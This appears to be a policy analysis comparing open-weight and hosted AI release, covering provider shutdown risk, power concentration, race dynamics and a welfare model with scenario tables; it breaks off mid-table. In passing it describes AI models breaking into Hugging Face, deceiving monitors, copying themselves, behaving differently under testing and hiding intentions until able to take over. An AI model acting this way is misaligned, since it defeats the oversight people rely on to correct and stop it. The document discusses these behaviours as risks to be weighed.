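An analyst can estimate the risk of depending on a provider by asking what could interrupt access, how likely that is and how much it would cost. In the best documented case, customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks after the US government's order of June 12. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back a few days before Fable returned.

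Anthropic disagreed with the order but could not protect its customers from it. The company wrote that the government had given only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws the method revealed were minor and already known. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The article warns that companies can depend on such a model without realizing it, for example if their software automatically adopts the provider's latest version.

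The cost of losing access to a model depends on what can replace it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to an older one. Suppose a company would lose $50,000 a day without any AI model and has a 10 percent chance each year of a 19-day interruption. Its expected loss is $95,000 a year. A fallback that does 80 percent of the work reduces that to $19,000, so it is worth up to $76,000 a year. An older hosted model is enough of a fallback for an order like the one in June. If the government restricted all of a provider's models, or every American provider, the company would need a model on its own machines or a foreign service.

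Changes in terms do less damage but probably happen more often. A provider can raise its prices, retire a version or tighten its refusals. The new data rule for Fable was one such change. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same version on the same terms.

Correlated failures are rarer than independent failures and potentially much worse. If 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing their AI system, and the failures are independent, an average of one hospital a year will lose its system and its neighbors can help. If all 100 use the same provider, there will usually be no failure, but about once a century they will all lose their systems together. Open weights prevent a remote shutdown, but hospitals that run the same model still share its flaws.

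Commey sets such losses to zero in the baseline, which therefore favors hosted access. Hosted access is best in 25.8 percent of combinations when the loss is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 percent when it is in the highest quarter.

### National dependence, with and without open weights

The shutdown alarmed governments as well as companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that it led other countries to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider both announcements responses to the order. But neither Z.ai nor Rio could have trained a model overnight, so the order can only have affected their timing and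 marketing.

The American government takes similar precautions. Commey cites a national-security memorandum, also from June 2026, which requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the AI systems their missions depend on.

A country that downloads a model can keep it, but depends on someone to publish the next one. In July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says China's commerce ministry had discussed options with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as strict as barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which developers freely release basic models, officials review frontier models, and the most sensitive ones stay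 inside China. When Beijing published its draft export controls in October, CNAS saw a possible turn away from open weights, which would affect countries that rely on them for autonomy.

An article in Lawfare identifies another kind of dependence, on the technology around the model. It compares open weights with the telecom equipment that Chinese companies once supplied on subsidized terms. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a bargaining position. The comparison is imperfect because a country can run Chinese weights on hardware from elsewhere. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers is in a much stronger position than one that pays Alibaba's cloud service to run it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises policymakers to look closely at how people deploy these models.

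### Whether open weights keep power from concentrating

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. If AI does a growing share of the world's work and a few companies control the best models, those companies can decide who uses them and for what. A government that can give the companies orders gains the same control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* frames this as a matter of ownership, since only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user.

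The most alarming version concerns coups. People seizing power have usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report that advanced AI could replace many of these people and so let a very small group take over. Exclusive access to the most capable systems would make this easier, so wider access could help protect against it.

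But publishing weights doesn't distribute the computing power to run them. CEPA, another Washington think tank, considers computing power the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close to parity. Suppose a government can run a million copies of a model and its opponents can run 100. Publishing the weights gives both sides equally good copies, but the government still has 10,000 times as many. One capable system may be enough to help the opponents check a budget for fraud or prepare a court case, but their 100 copies would be little use against a government that monitors every phone call.

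The best models may also stay closed. In October, closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Developers that publish their weights can stop doing so. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing the weights. A company or government could also keep its strongest model secret, and publishing a weaker one would not reveal it.

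Open weights can even help a government that abuses its power. A company that hosts its model may refuse to assist with repression, but it cannot control how a government uses a downloaded copy. The company's ability to refuse is weak protection against its own government, which can pressure the company or take control of it.

Concentration of power is therefore a good reason to make sure that capable open models continue to exist, but a weaker reason to publish any particular model, especially if a similar one is already available or few people could run it.

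### Shared oversight and guaranteed access

Other measures could limit the power of those who control closed models. Independent auditors could check who uses a developer's strongest systems and whether anyone has trained hidden loyalties into those systems. Lawmakers could give courts, legislatures and opposition parties access to the same models the executive uses. They could also require providers to serve all lawful customers on equal terms and to give notice before withdrawing a model. A trusted third party could hold a copy of the weights and keep the service running if the provider stopped.

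Notice from the provider would not have kept Fable available, because the government overruled the provider. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. A process that required written evidence and allowed a quick appeal would have given customers some protection in June.

Unlike open weights, oversight can extend to computing power and to models that a developer keeps secret. But it works only while auditors, courts and legislatures remain independent, and someone planning a coup would try to control them. A downloaded model keeps working without them. Oversight and open weights protect against different failures, so a country worried about concentrated power has reason to want both.

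### Why a developer's own ranking misleads

A developer's preferred release policy is a poor guide to the best one for society, even though developers know their models better than anyone. Commey describes a private developer as maximizing its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Hosted access protects the developer's subscription revenue, customer data and control over the products that others build. Publishing the model can make it a technical standard or undercut a rival that sells something similar, while other people suffer most of the harm from any misuse.

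The table shows how this can lead to mistakes in both directions. It gives the effects of publishing a model for two invented developers, each bearing 10 percent of the harm.

| Effect of publishing | Developer with large hosted revenue | Developer with little hosted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | −6 | +3 |
| Benefit to everyone else | +15 | +4 |
| Total harm | −5 | −12 |
| Result for the developer | −6.5 | +1.8 |
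| Result for society | +4 | −5 |

The developer with large hosted revenue withholds a model it should publish, and the developer with little hosted revenue publishes one it should withhold. Making developers liable for all the harm would correct only the second mistake. The result of publishing would fall to −9 for the developer with little hosted revenue, so it would withhold its model. For the other developer, the result would fall from −6.5 to −11, giving it even more reason not to publish. It would publish only if someone paid it for the benefits that others receive.

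Governments have their own interests in open release. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing supports open weights partly because they offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimize for. These are sensible reasons for China, but they don't show whether a release benefits the rest of the world.

Requiring openness can also backfire, as Xu and colleagues show with a two-period mathematical model. A developer sets a price for its AI model and decides how much reusable information to publish. Another company builds a product on the AI model and gets better at working with it. In the second period a rival developer appears, and the published information makes it easier for the company to switch to the rival.

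The developer's choice depends on how much its customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high price and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns more, the developer publishes less to keep the customer. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer can publish more again and charge a low price, because the customer's experience will keep it from leaving.

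In that last case, a rule requiring full openness means the developer can't keep the customer, so it raises its price while it can. The customer may then invest less in its product than it would have without the rule. Society is worse off if the loss from lower investment exceeds the later gain from easier switching. This result comes from a theoretical model that leaves out misuse. The problem can disappear if companies can carry their experience from one AI model to another, so a government that wants more competition could start by making it easier to switch.

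## Longer-run scenarios: races, loss of control and late correction

Releasing a model can affect how people build later models as well as what they do with the released one. If the release helps rivals catch up, the leading developer may have less time to make its next model safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether more openness would make the arrival of very advanced AI go better or worse. He includes both AI that matches people in general ability and AI that far exceeds them, which he calls superintelligence.

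He judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design advanced AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions empowered by these systems to use them for the common good.

### Openness about what?

A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others, and Bostrom reaches a different verdict on each.

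| What the developer shares | Bostrom's long-run verdict |
|---|---|
| Source code and scientific results | Risky late in development, because rivals catch up |
| Data | Much the same as code, with added privacy concerns |
| Safety techniques | Good, if sharing them reveals little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good, because it builds trust |

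His list has no separate entry for weights. Publishing weights gives others a working system, as publishing code might, but reveals much less about how to build the next one.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggests dividing even the code. A developer could publish the part that defines a system's goal and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system.

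Sharing safety techniques may be less clearly good than Bostrom thinks. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors may accept bigger risks than would be best for humanity, so better safety techniques do not always reduce the total risk. Suppose a company will launch a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. It holds back a system with a 20 percent chance, but launches it once a shared technique cuts the chance to 8 percent. The world then faces an 8 percent chance of catastrophe from a system that would otherwise have been held back.

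Openness about capabilities has a similar complication. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a model of firms that would all be safer if they stopped racing. When a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, some extra transparency can therefore make an early stop less likely, but a lot more makes one possible again. When trust is low, every stable outcome in the model ends in disaster.

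### Faster progress and a closer race

Openness probably speeds up AI research a little, at least if developers choose it. Requiring openness could slow research by making new ideas less profitable. Faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner and might help people deal with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but it would also leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research is already fairly open, so it gains less from further openness than other AI research does and could fall behind. Bostrom gives these effects little weight because he expects openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

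He is much more worried about a closer race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. The leader then loses two options:

- It can't pause. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A leader that is two months ahead would have to give up its lead to do that work.
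- It can't accept a slower but safer system. If safety measures make an AI run a hundred times slower, only a developer with a large lead can afford them.

The number of competitors matters as well as the size of the lead. In a large enough group, at least one developer will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this reasoning to OpenAI's early years. It argues that a credible rival made DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, more dangerous.

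### Who ends up in control

A closer race makes it less likely that one small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, which is the long-run version of the worry about concentrated power. But openness can also help small groups win. In Bostrom's model, AI requires several key ideas that arrive at random. Suppose it requires three, and a researcher has about a 1 percent chance of having any particular one in a year. If nobody publishes, a team of ten is about 870 times as likely as a lone researcher to have all three within the year. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is only about ten times as likely to find it.

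That applies if ideas are the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is computing power, openness favors whoever can buy the most of it, usually existing governments and large companies. The cost of training leading models in 2026 makes this second case more realistic.

Openness also reduces the chance of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single world authority, democratic or tyrannical, that can solve global coordination problems. He fears that without one, some future technology will make destruction easy and protection hard, and one of many independent actors will eventually use it. Competing owners might also create huge numbers of digital workers with no regard for their welfare, and move them abroad if a country passed laws to protect them.

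Bostrom doubts that many AIs will keep each other in check, as some supporters of openness hope. He compares people to the other human species that once shared the planet, which gained nothing from competition among *Homo sapiens*. Open development also encourages developers to use the same designs, so their AIs may all have the same flaw.

### What outsiders contribute

The best long-run argument for openness in Bostrom's analysis is that outsiders can help with safety. Developers get constant feedback on how capable their system is but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. Outside researchers may correct this self-deception and also care more about the public good than about performance.

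A commitment to share could also reduce the pressure to race, because if every developer expects to benefit no matter who wins, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But the commitment has to be hard to reverse, which conflicts with another of Bostrom's suggestions, that a project could start out open and close when its work gets dangerous. Early openness does little harm because the information would have spread anyway, but a developer that is free to close later has not really promised to share. Openness can also become a norm that is difficult to abandon at the right time.

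### Why the verdict depends on time and on who counts

Bostrom considers almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term, because it spreads existing techniques and makes products cheaper. He also expects a gain in the medium term, though less confidently. He worries about the last stage before superintelligence, when losing a few months could mean skipping essential safety work.

Even for that stage, the verdict depends on whose interests count. If only people alive today count, getting superintelligence slightly earlier could save many lives, assuming it greatly extends life, because almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. People alive today also gain from a closer race if it spreads the benefits more widely, since a small share of an enormously rich future would be worth far more to each person than nothing. If future generations count equally, a few years'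 delay hardly matters, and the priority is to avoid existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Bostrom thinks a closer race has negative effects by that standard.

Bostrom returns to the interests of existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Olle Häggström,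 in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A developer can pause briefly at the end only if no one else would overtake it during the pause. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has some reason to oppose releases that let rivals catch up just before then.

### Alexander's case against open AI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would make their work available to everyone. Sam Altman expected that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). His argument goes like this:

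1. A careful developer, Dr. Good, is racing a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. The hope is that the race won't be fair, because the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give the careful side a lead.
3. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and launch the system while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person in the world then sets the pace.
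4. This is disastrous if AI goes from far below human ability to far above it very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and is also hard to control. There would be no time for other AIs to restrain it, and tests on the weaker version might reveal little about the stronger one.

Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, since the main question is then who owns the AI. But he thought governments could deal with a company that gained power gradually. If AI let a company overpower a government before the government could react, that would mean progress was fast, so the danger in step 4 would return.

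Step 3 is the weak point, because someone who downloads a system may not be able to run or improve it. In a January 2016 email published by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described the danger as coming from an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", and expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March 2016, Hibbard also answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to the scale of computing that human-level AI would need. OpenAI writes that it learned in 2017, while building an AI to play a video game, that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined.

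Alexander revised his view in August 2026 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He writes that in 2015 he and others pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who had it could become a leading developer. Now, he says, people with the weights "can use it but not improve upon it". He describes himself as neutral on open weights, though he doubts that they will last.

The revision is mostly right but goes a little too far. Anysphere improved Kimi K2.5 for coding by fine-tuning it, and a laboratory with ample computing power could learn more from a rival's weights than a hobbyist could. Publishing weights therefore helps existing competitors more than it creates new ones. That makes Bostrom's large pool of careless developers less likely, but does little to reduce the chance of a close race among the few companies and governments that can afford to take part.

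### When racing developers choose openness

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the choice between open and closed release as a game between companies or countries. Each player starts from its own level of progress and chooses to be closed (0), fully open (1) or, in one version, something in between, such as publishing only weights. A player that opens gains progress from the community through bug fixes, improvements and easier recruitment, but its rivals also gain by building on what it published.

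Each player wants to maximize its own progress minus that of its best rival. A player therefore opens if doing so adds more to its own progress, through the community's contributions, than to its best rival's. The table applies this rule to an invented race in which the leader has 100 points of progress, the runner-up 95 and the laggard 70.

| Who might open | Own gain | Rivals' gains | Effect on its position | Opens? |
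|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | runner-up 6, laggard 8 | from 5 ahead to 2 ahead | No |
| Runner-up | 3 | leader 4, laggard 6 | from 5 behind to 6 behind | No |
| Laggard | 4 | leader 1, runner-up 1 | from 30 behind to 27 behind | Yes |

Developers that are behind have the most reason to release their weights, because the leader has little to learn from them. Consistent with this, *Open Weight Durability* (2026) predicts that a Chinese laboratory whose models beat Claude and GPT would probably stop publishing its weights. If so, open models will tend to stay behind the frontier, and a country that relies on them risks losing access to new ones if its suppliers take the lead.

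Mladenovic and colleagues leave risk out of the model and measure social benefit by total progress. As long as openness helps everyone, that measure always favors more of it. To say anything about safety, we have to add Bostrom's assumption that a leader with a bigger lead has more room to be careful. The rule then has these consequences:

- If the leader opens by choice, its lead grows, which lowers the risk.
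- If the runner-up opens by choice, it closes in on the leader, which raises the risk.
- If a distant laggard opens, the risk rises only if its work helps the runner-up more than the leader.
- If a law makes the leader open against its interests, its lead shrinks. In the example, it would fall from five points to two.

Bostrom's assumption may not hold for everyone in the race. An experimental game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lets companies take safe steps, which cost money and bring one unit of progress, or unsafe steps, which bring 1.5 units but add to the chance of a setback. A company two units behind a careful rival needs four unsafe steps in a row to catch up. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates that being behind leads players to take such risks. A large lead may therefore make the leader more careful but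 its pursuers more reckless. However, a setback in this game hurts only the winner that took the risks, whereas an uncontrolled AI could harm everyone.

A leader might also use openness to persuade a rival to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range.

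### If the leading models can be controlled

Suppose developers learn to control their best models, but people can remove those controls from open ones. Alexander estimates that open models lag the best ones by about six months, near the upper end of the recent estimates. He argues that the controlled models would have those months to warn people and help them prepare. Even after that, the controlled models would be more capable than the open ones, and he expects defenders to have the advantage.

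Six months is enough time for some preparations, such as patching a browser and many other programs. It is too short to develop a vaccine like Moderna's, which took most of a year, and few legislatures pass a major law that quickly.

Pausing can also use up the lead. If the leader pauses for six months to work on safety while open developers keep going, they will catch up by the time it resumes. A three-month pause would leave three months of warning. Followers that depend on distilling the leader's models would probably slow down too, preserving some of the gap. But a lead over open models gives the leader no room to pause if another closed developer is only a month behind.

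Computing power also matters for a rogue AI. An uncontrolled copy on a few rented machines would face controlled models running on most of the world's chips, so Alexander's optimism is reasonable here. It is less reasonable for a biological attack, where an older model may be good enough and the defenders' better model can't undo an infection.

### If nobody can control them

Alexander points out that no one yet knows how to align AI, including closed companies. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a closed developer. If no one can control a model, keeping its weights private may seem pointless.

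Keeping a model closed still limits how many copies exist and how many people run them. Suppose each operator has a 1 percent chance a year of causing an uncontrolled disaster, independently of the others. With five operators, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5 percent, and with 500 it is more than 99 percent. This is a strong argument for closed release if disasters come from careless setups or rare circumstances. But if the flaw is in the model itself and appears wherever the model runs, five operators are nearly as dangerous as 500.

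*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host also keeps controls that publication gives up, such as monitoring a model and discontinuing it. These controls help with a model that sometimes pursues the wrong aim but can't yet hide it or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI could stop the models in its own test, but it couldn't have stopped copies on other people's machines. A model able to deceive its monitors and copy itself elsewhere would defeat most of these controls, so the only real protection would be not to build or run it. A closed developer can still make that choice, provided it recognizes the danger and its rivals don't go ahead anyway.

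Open release leaves fewer places to intervene. Tse and colleagues therefore rely more on interventions in pre-training, the first, large-scale phase of training, and in the wider ecosystem around the model. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about weapons, but it is much less clear what a developer would remove to keep it from acquiring the wrong goals.

Closed release has a serious drawback in this situation, because outsiders can't check a developer's belief that its model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for secure access for independent third parties, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Such access would provide much of the outside scrutiny Bostrom wants without letting everyone run the model.

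### When models speed up AI research

Developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, according to the Singapore document. If models also speed up the research that produces their successors, a lag of a few months means something different.

Suppose open developers start six months behind the leader. Over the next year, the leader uses its best models to do three years' worth of research at the old pace, and the open developers use weaker ones to do two. The leader is now ahead by a year and a half of old-pace research, which the open developers need nine months to cover at their faster pace. The gap in capability has tripled even though the lag in time has grown only by half. Legislatures and vaccine manufacturers would have nine months to prepare for advances that used to take eighteen months.

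The leader may also keep its best model for its own research, so that nobody outside knows how large the gap is. Closing the weights does not prevent this and could make it worse. The Singapore document recommends measuring how much AI research is automated and building secure systems that alert authorities when a developer's internal use passes a regulatory threshold.

Automated research also weakens Alexander's revision. Someone who downloads a model that can do AI research can use it to do the work of a research team. They would still need chips for experiments, so the computing bottleneck remains, but the model might find ways to achieve more with fewer chips. A release that is harmless to the race in 2026 could matter much more once models can do this research.

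### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander recommends not fighting for limits on open weights yet. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even too strongly, once one has begun, and cites September 11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. In his view, campaigning early uses up political support, so it is worthwhile only when waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. He thinks it would be too late for a takeover by a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks society can wait to act on hacking, because governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

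Biological attacks are the hardest case for him. He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that kills two people instead of one would then bring a ban. But a median barely reflects rare catastrophes. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is still zero, while the average is 10,000.

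Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may happen between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that attacks come at random, that AI makes them more effective at a steady rate, and that governments need a year after the first attack to impose limits. The table gives the chance that those limits take effect before attacks are a thousand times as effective.

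| Effectiveness doubles every | Time from 2 to 1,000 times | One attack every 2 years | One attack every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 83% | 30% |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 22% | 5% |

With these invented inputs, waiting works well only in the top left case. Alexander replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent, which would move us toward the left of the table, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway. Both points are plausible. But a single new model could bring much of the increase at once, as happened with cyber capabilities in April 2026. The first attack also serves as a warning only if investigators realize that AI helped, and a model running on the attacker's own computer may leave no trace.

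A ban on new releases would leave earlier models in circulation permanently. If the first attack comes when AI has made attacks ten times as effective, and a ban takes a year to pass, developers can keep publishing stronger models during that year. By the time the ban passes, the best public model will make attacks 40 times as effective if that multiplier doubles every six months, or 640 times if it doubles every two months. A ban in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere kept publishing.

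The argument for waiting is therefore fairly strong for ordinary cybercrime, where the damage is frequent, visible and mostly repairable, but weak for pandemics, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

It is also advice for campaigners with limited political support. A developer can hold back a biologically dangerous model without a law requiring it. It could also announce in advance which test results would make it stop publishing, which would make stopping easier later. Governments can take steps short of a ban, such as requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Unlike a ban, screening also protects against models that people have already downloaded, and it can begin before an attack.

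## Combining the estimates: which policy wins under which conditions

To rank the release policies, an analyst has to put delays, attacks, protection and other benefits on one scale. Commey does this with a welfare function, which gives each policy a score:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the yearly benefit outside security, H(t) is the expected yearly harm, ρ is the discount rate and I is the one-time loss from irreversibility. The formula adds up each year's benefit minus its expected harm, giving later years less weight, and then subtracts the irreversible loss. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, an effect two years from now counts about half as much as one today.

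Harm has two parts. One is opportunistic misuse, m. The other depends on how far sophisticated adversaries are ahead of defenders:

gap = 0.05 + q_S (once adversaries have the capability) − (q_D + ηn) (once defenders have it)

The 0.05 is the adversaries' initial lead, and q_S and q_D are the capability's direct usefulness to each group (1.10 and 0.95). The variable n is defensive reach, and η is the extra protection from having many different defenders take part (0.55).

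The scores have no natural unit, so only the differences between policies matter. The analyst also has to supply a number for how bad a catastrophe would be, because the function can't calculate it.

### The substitution rate at which release overtakes hosted access

In the simpler version of the model, harm rises in proportion to capability. One unit of adversary capability causes α units of harm, and one unit of defender capability prevents β units. Commey gives no baseline values for these weights, so the calculations here use 1 for both.

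The access formula given earlier implies that a group that has to find a substitute has the capability for λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time. At the baseline rates, this share is 73 percent for adversaries and 67 percent for defenders. The table compares hosted access with safeguarded open release, in units per year.

| | Hosted access | Safeguarded open weights | Effect of release on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
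| Benefits outside security | 0.08 | 0.34 | +0.26 |
| Harm from sophisticated adversaries | 0.80 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Harm that defenders prevent | 0.70 | 1.31 | +0.61 |
| Opportunistic misuse | 0.02 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Irreversible loss, as a yearly amount | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Release comes out ahead by 0.23 a year, or 0.64 in total after dividing by the discount rate.

Only the second row depends on how fast adversaries find substitutes. Release gives them the capability for the rest of the time, ρ/(λ_S + ρ), and so adds αq_S × ρ/(λ_S + ρ) to yearly harm. Call the net gain from all the other rows G, which is 0.52 here. Release wins if G is larger than the added harm. Solving for the rate at which the two are equal gives the threshold:

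λ* = ρ × (αq_S / G − 1)

With the baseline values, λ* is 0.35 × (1.10/0.52 − 1), or about 0.39 a year. Hosted access wins only if adversaries need more than about 2.6 years on average to find a substitute. In the baseline they need just over one year, so release wins.

There is no threshold in two cases. If G is zero or negative, release does no good even before counting its effect on adversaries, so hosted access wins at every rate. If G is larger than αq_S, release wins even if adversaries would never have found a substitute.

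| Change from the baseline | Threshold λ* | Lead of release when λ_S is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | +0.64 |
| Opportunistic misuse of 1.4 instead of 0.62 | 1.15 | −0.11 |
| Irreversible loss of 2 instead of 0.38 | none: hosted access always wins | −0.98 |
| Adversary capability does twice the harm | 1.13 | −0.20 |
| Network productivity η of 0.1 instead of 0.55 | 1.74 | −0.32 |
| Network productivity η of 1.2 | 0.03 | +2.04 |
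| Hosted access serves defenders from the first day | 1.89 | −0.35 |
| Release brings other benefits of 0.95 a year instead of 0.34 | none: release always wins | +2.39 |

Several of these changes reverse the ranking even though adversaries find substitutes as fast as before, so a fast substitution rate alone does not justify a release.

The irreversible loss matters most where a disaster is possible. Hosted access overtakes release once that loss exceeds about 1.02, which is 0.64 above the baseline. A disaster with a loss of 100 units would be as bad as about 160 years of opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and the ranking would reverse if release added a 0.64 percent chance of one. Nobody can currently tell a 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic from a 1 percent chance, so for a model that might help cause one, precise estimates of the other inputs do little to settle the decision.

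The two rows on network productivity illustrate what Commey calls the defensive network result. Extra productivity from wide participation favors release whenever (1 − f) × n for the open model is larger than λ_D/(λ_D + ρ) × n for the hosted one, where f is the share of defensive work that safeguards obstruct. At the baseline, the values are 0.87 for the open model and 0.12 for the hosted one, so the condition holds easily. It could fail if a hosted service reached nearly every defender and the open model's safeguards obstructed much of their work. The condition also assumes that more participants produce more protection, which is true only if those participants fix problems.

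The second-to-last row changes Commey's assumption that dispersed defenders under the hosted policy get nothing useful until they find a substitute. That assumption fits a service that excludes most of them, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, but not an ordinary commercial service that a volunteer can use today. If defenders got adequate access within about four and a half months on average, and everything else stayed at the baseline, hosted access would win. An analyst should therefore find out whom the service admits and what it lets them do before comparing hosted access with release.

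### Why a head start comes first at the baseline

The full model covers all four policies, and in it, harm grows faster as the gap widens. Under hosted access, the contest between adversaries and defenders causes 0.46 units of harm a year when neither group has the capability, 0.49 when both do, and 1.24 when only adversaries do. That last situation takes up 16 percent of the discounted time but causes 35 percent of the contest's harm.

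Commey reports these scores at the baseline. All are negative because the harms exceed the benefits the model counts.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 |
| Hosted access | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restriction | −1.955 |

In the equations, the window wins mainly because it postpones harms, and later harms count for less. Compared with immediate release, it gains 0.27 by postponing opportunistic misuse and 0.17 by postponing the irreversible loss. It loses 0.22 in other benefits and 0.17 from the delay itself. The contest between adversaries and defenders also turns out 0.01 worse, because a window reaches fewer defenders than publication does.

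Shorter windows make little difference. A three-month window scores −1.113, practically the same as immediate release, and a one-year window scores −1.082. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading the best length, 1.72 years, as a recommendation because it is so close to the cap.

If hosted access served defenders from the first day, its score would rise from −1.459 to −0.945 and beat all three other policies.

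### What 2,048 settings show

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, hosted access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent.

Safeguarded release's 43.6 percent share is the portion of combinations in which it won, not the probability that it is the right policy for a particular model. Each combination counts equally, however plausible or implausible it is. The shares also change with the ranges. Hosted access won in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, compared with 33.4 percent for safeguarded release with the wider ranges. Hosted access's 18.3 percent share therefore depends on the choice of ranges and is not, on its own, evidence against that policy.

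How the winner changes with each input is more informative. Hosted access won 2.5 percent of the combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Safeguarded release's share of wins rose from 26.8 to 60.4 percent between the lowest and highest quarters for network productivity. Minimally restricted release's share fell from 11.4 to 2.2 percent as its extra irreversible loss grew.

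Commey also varied the amount of misuse and how quickly adversaries find substitutes, keeping everything else at the baseline. With almost no misuse, minimally restricted weights win, because safeguards obstruct people and there is little misuse to deter. Safeguarded release wins with moderate misuse, and the window wins with more. Hosted access wins when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

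In 6.9 percent of the combinations, the best policy led the next by less than 0.01 units, compared with a typical lead of 0.227. Most of these near ties were wins for the defender-first window, and they made up 118 of its 642 wins. When two policies are this close, a developer should choose the one that is easier to reverse, because the difference in score is too small to decide between them.

### Five scenarios

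The table applies the analysis to five situations. The favored policies are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections and the calculations below the table.

| Scenario | Decisive inputs | Favored policy | What would flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
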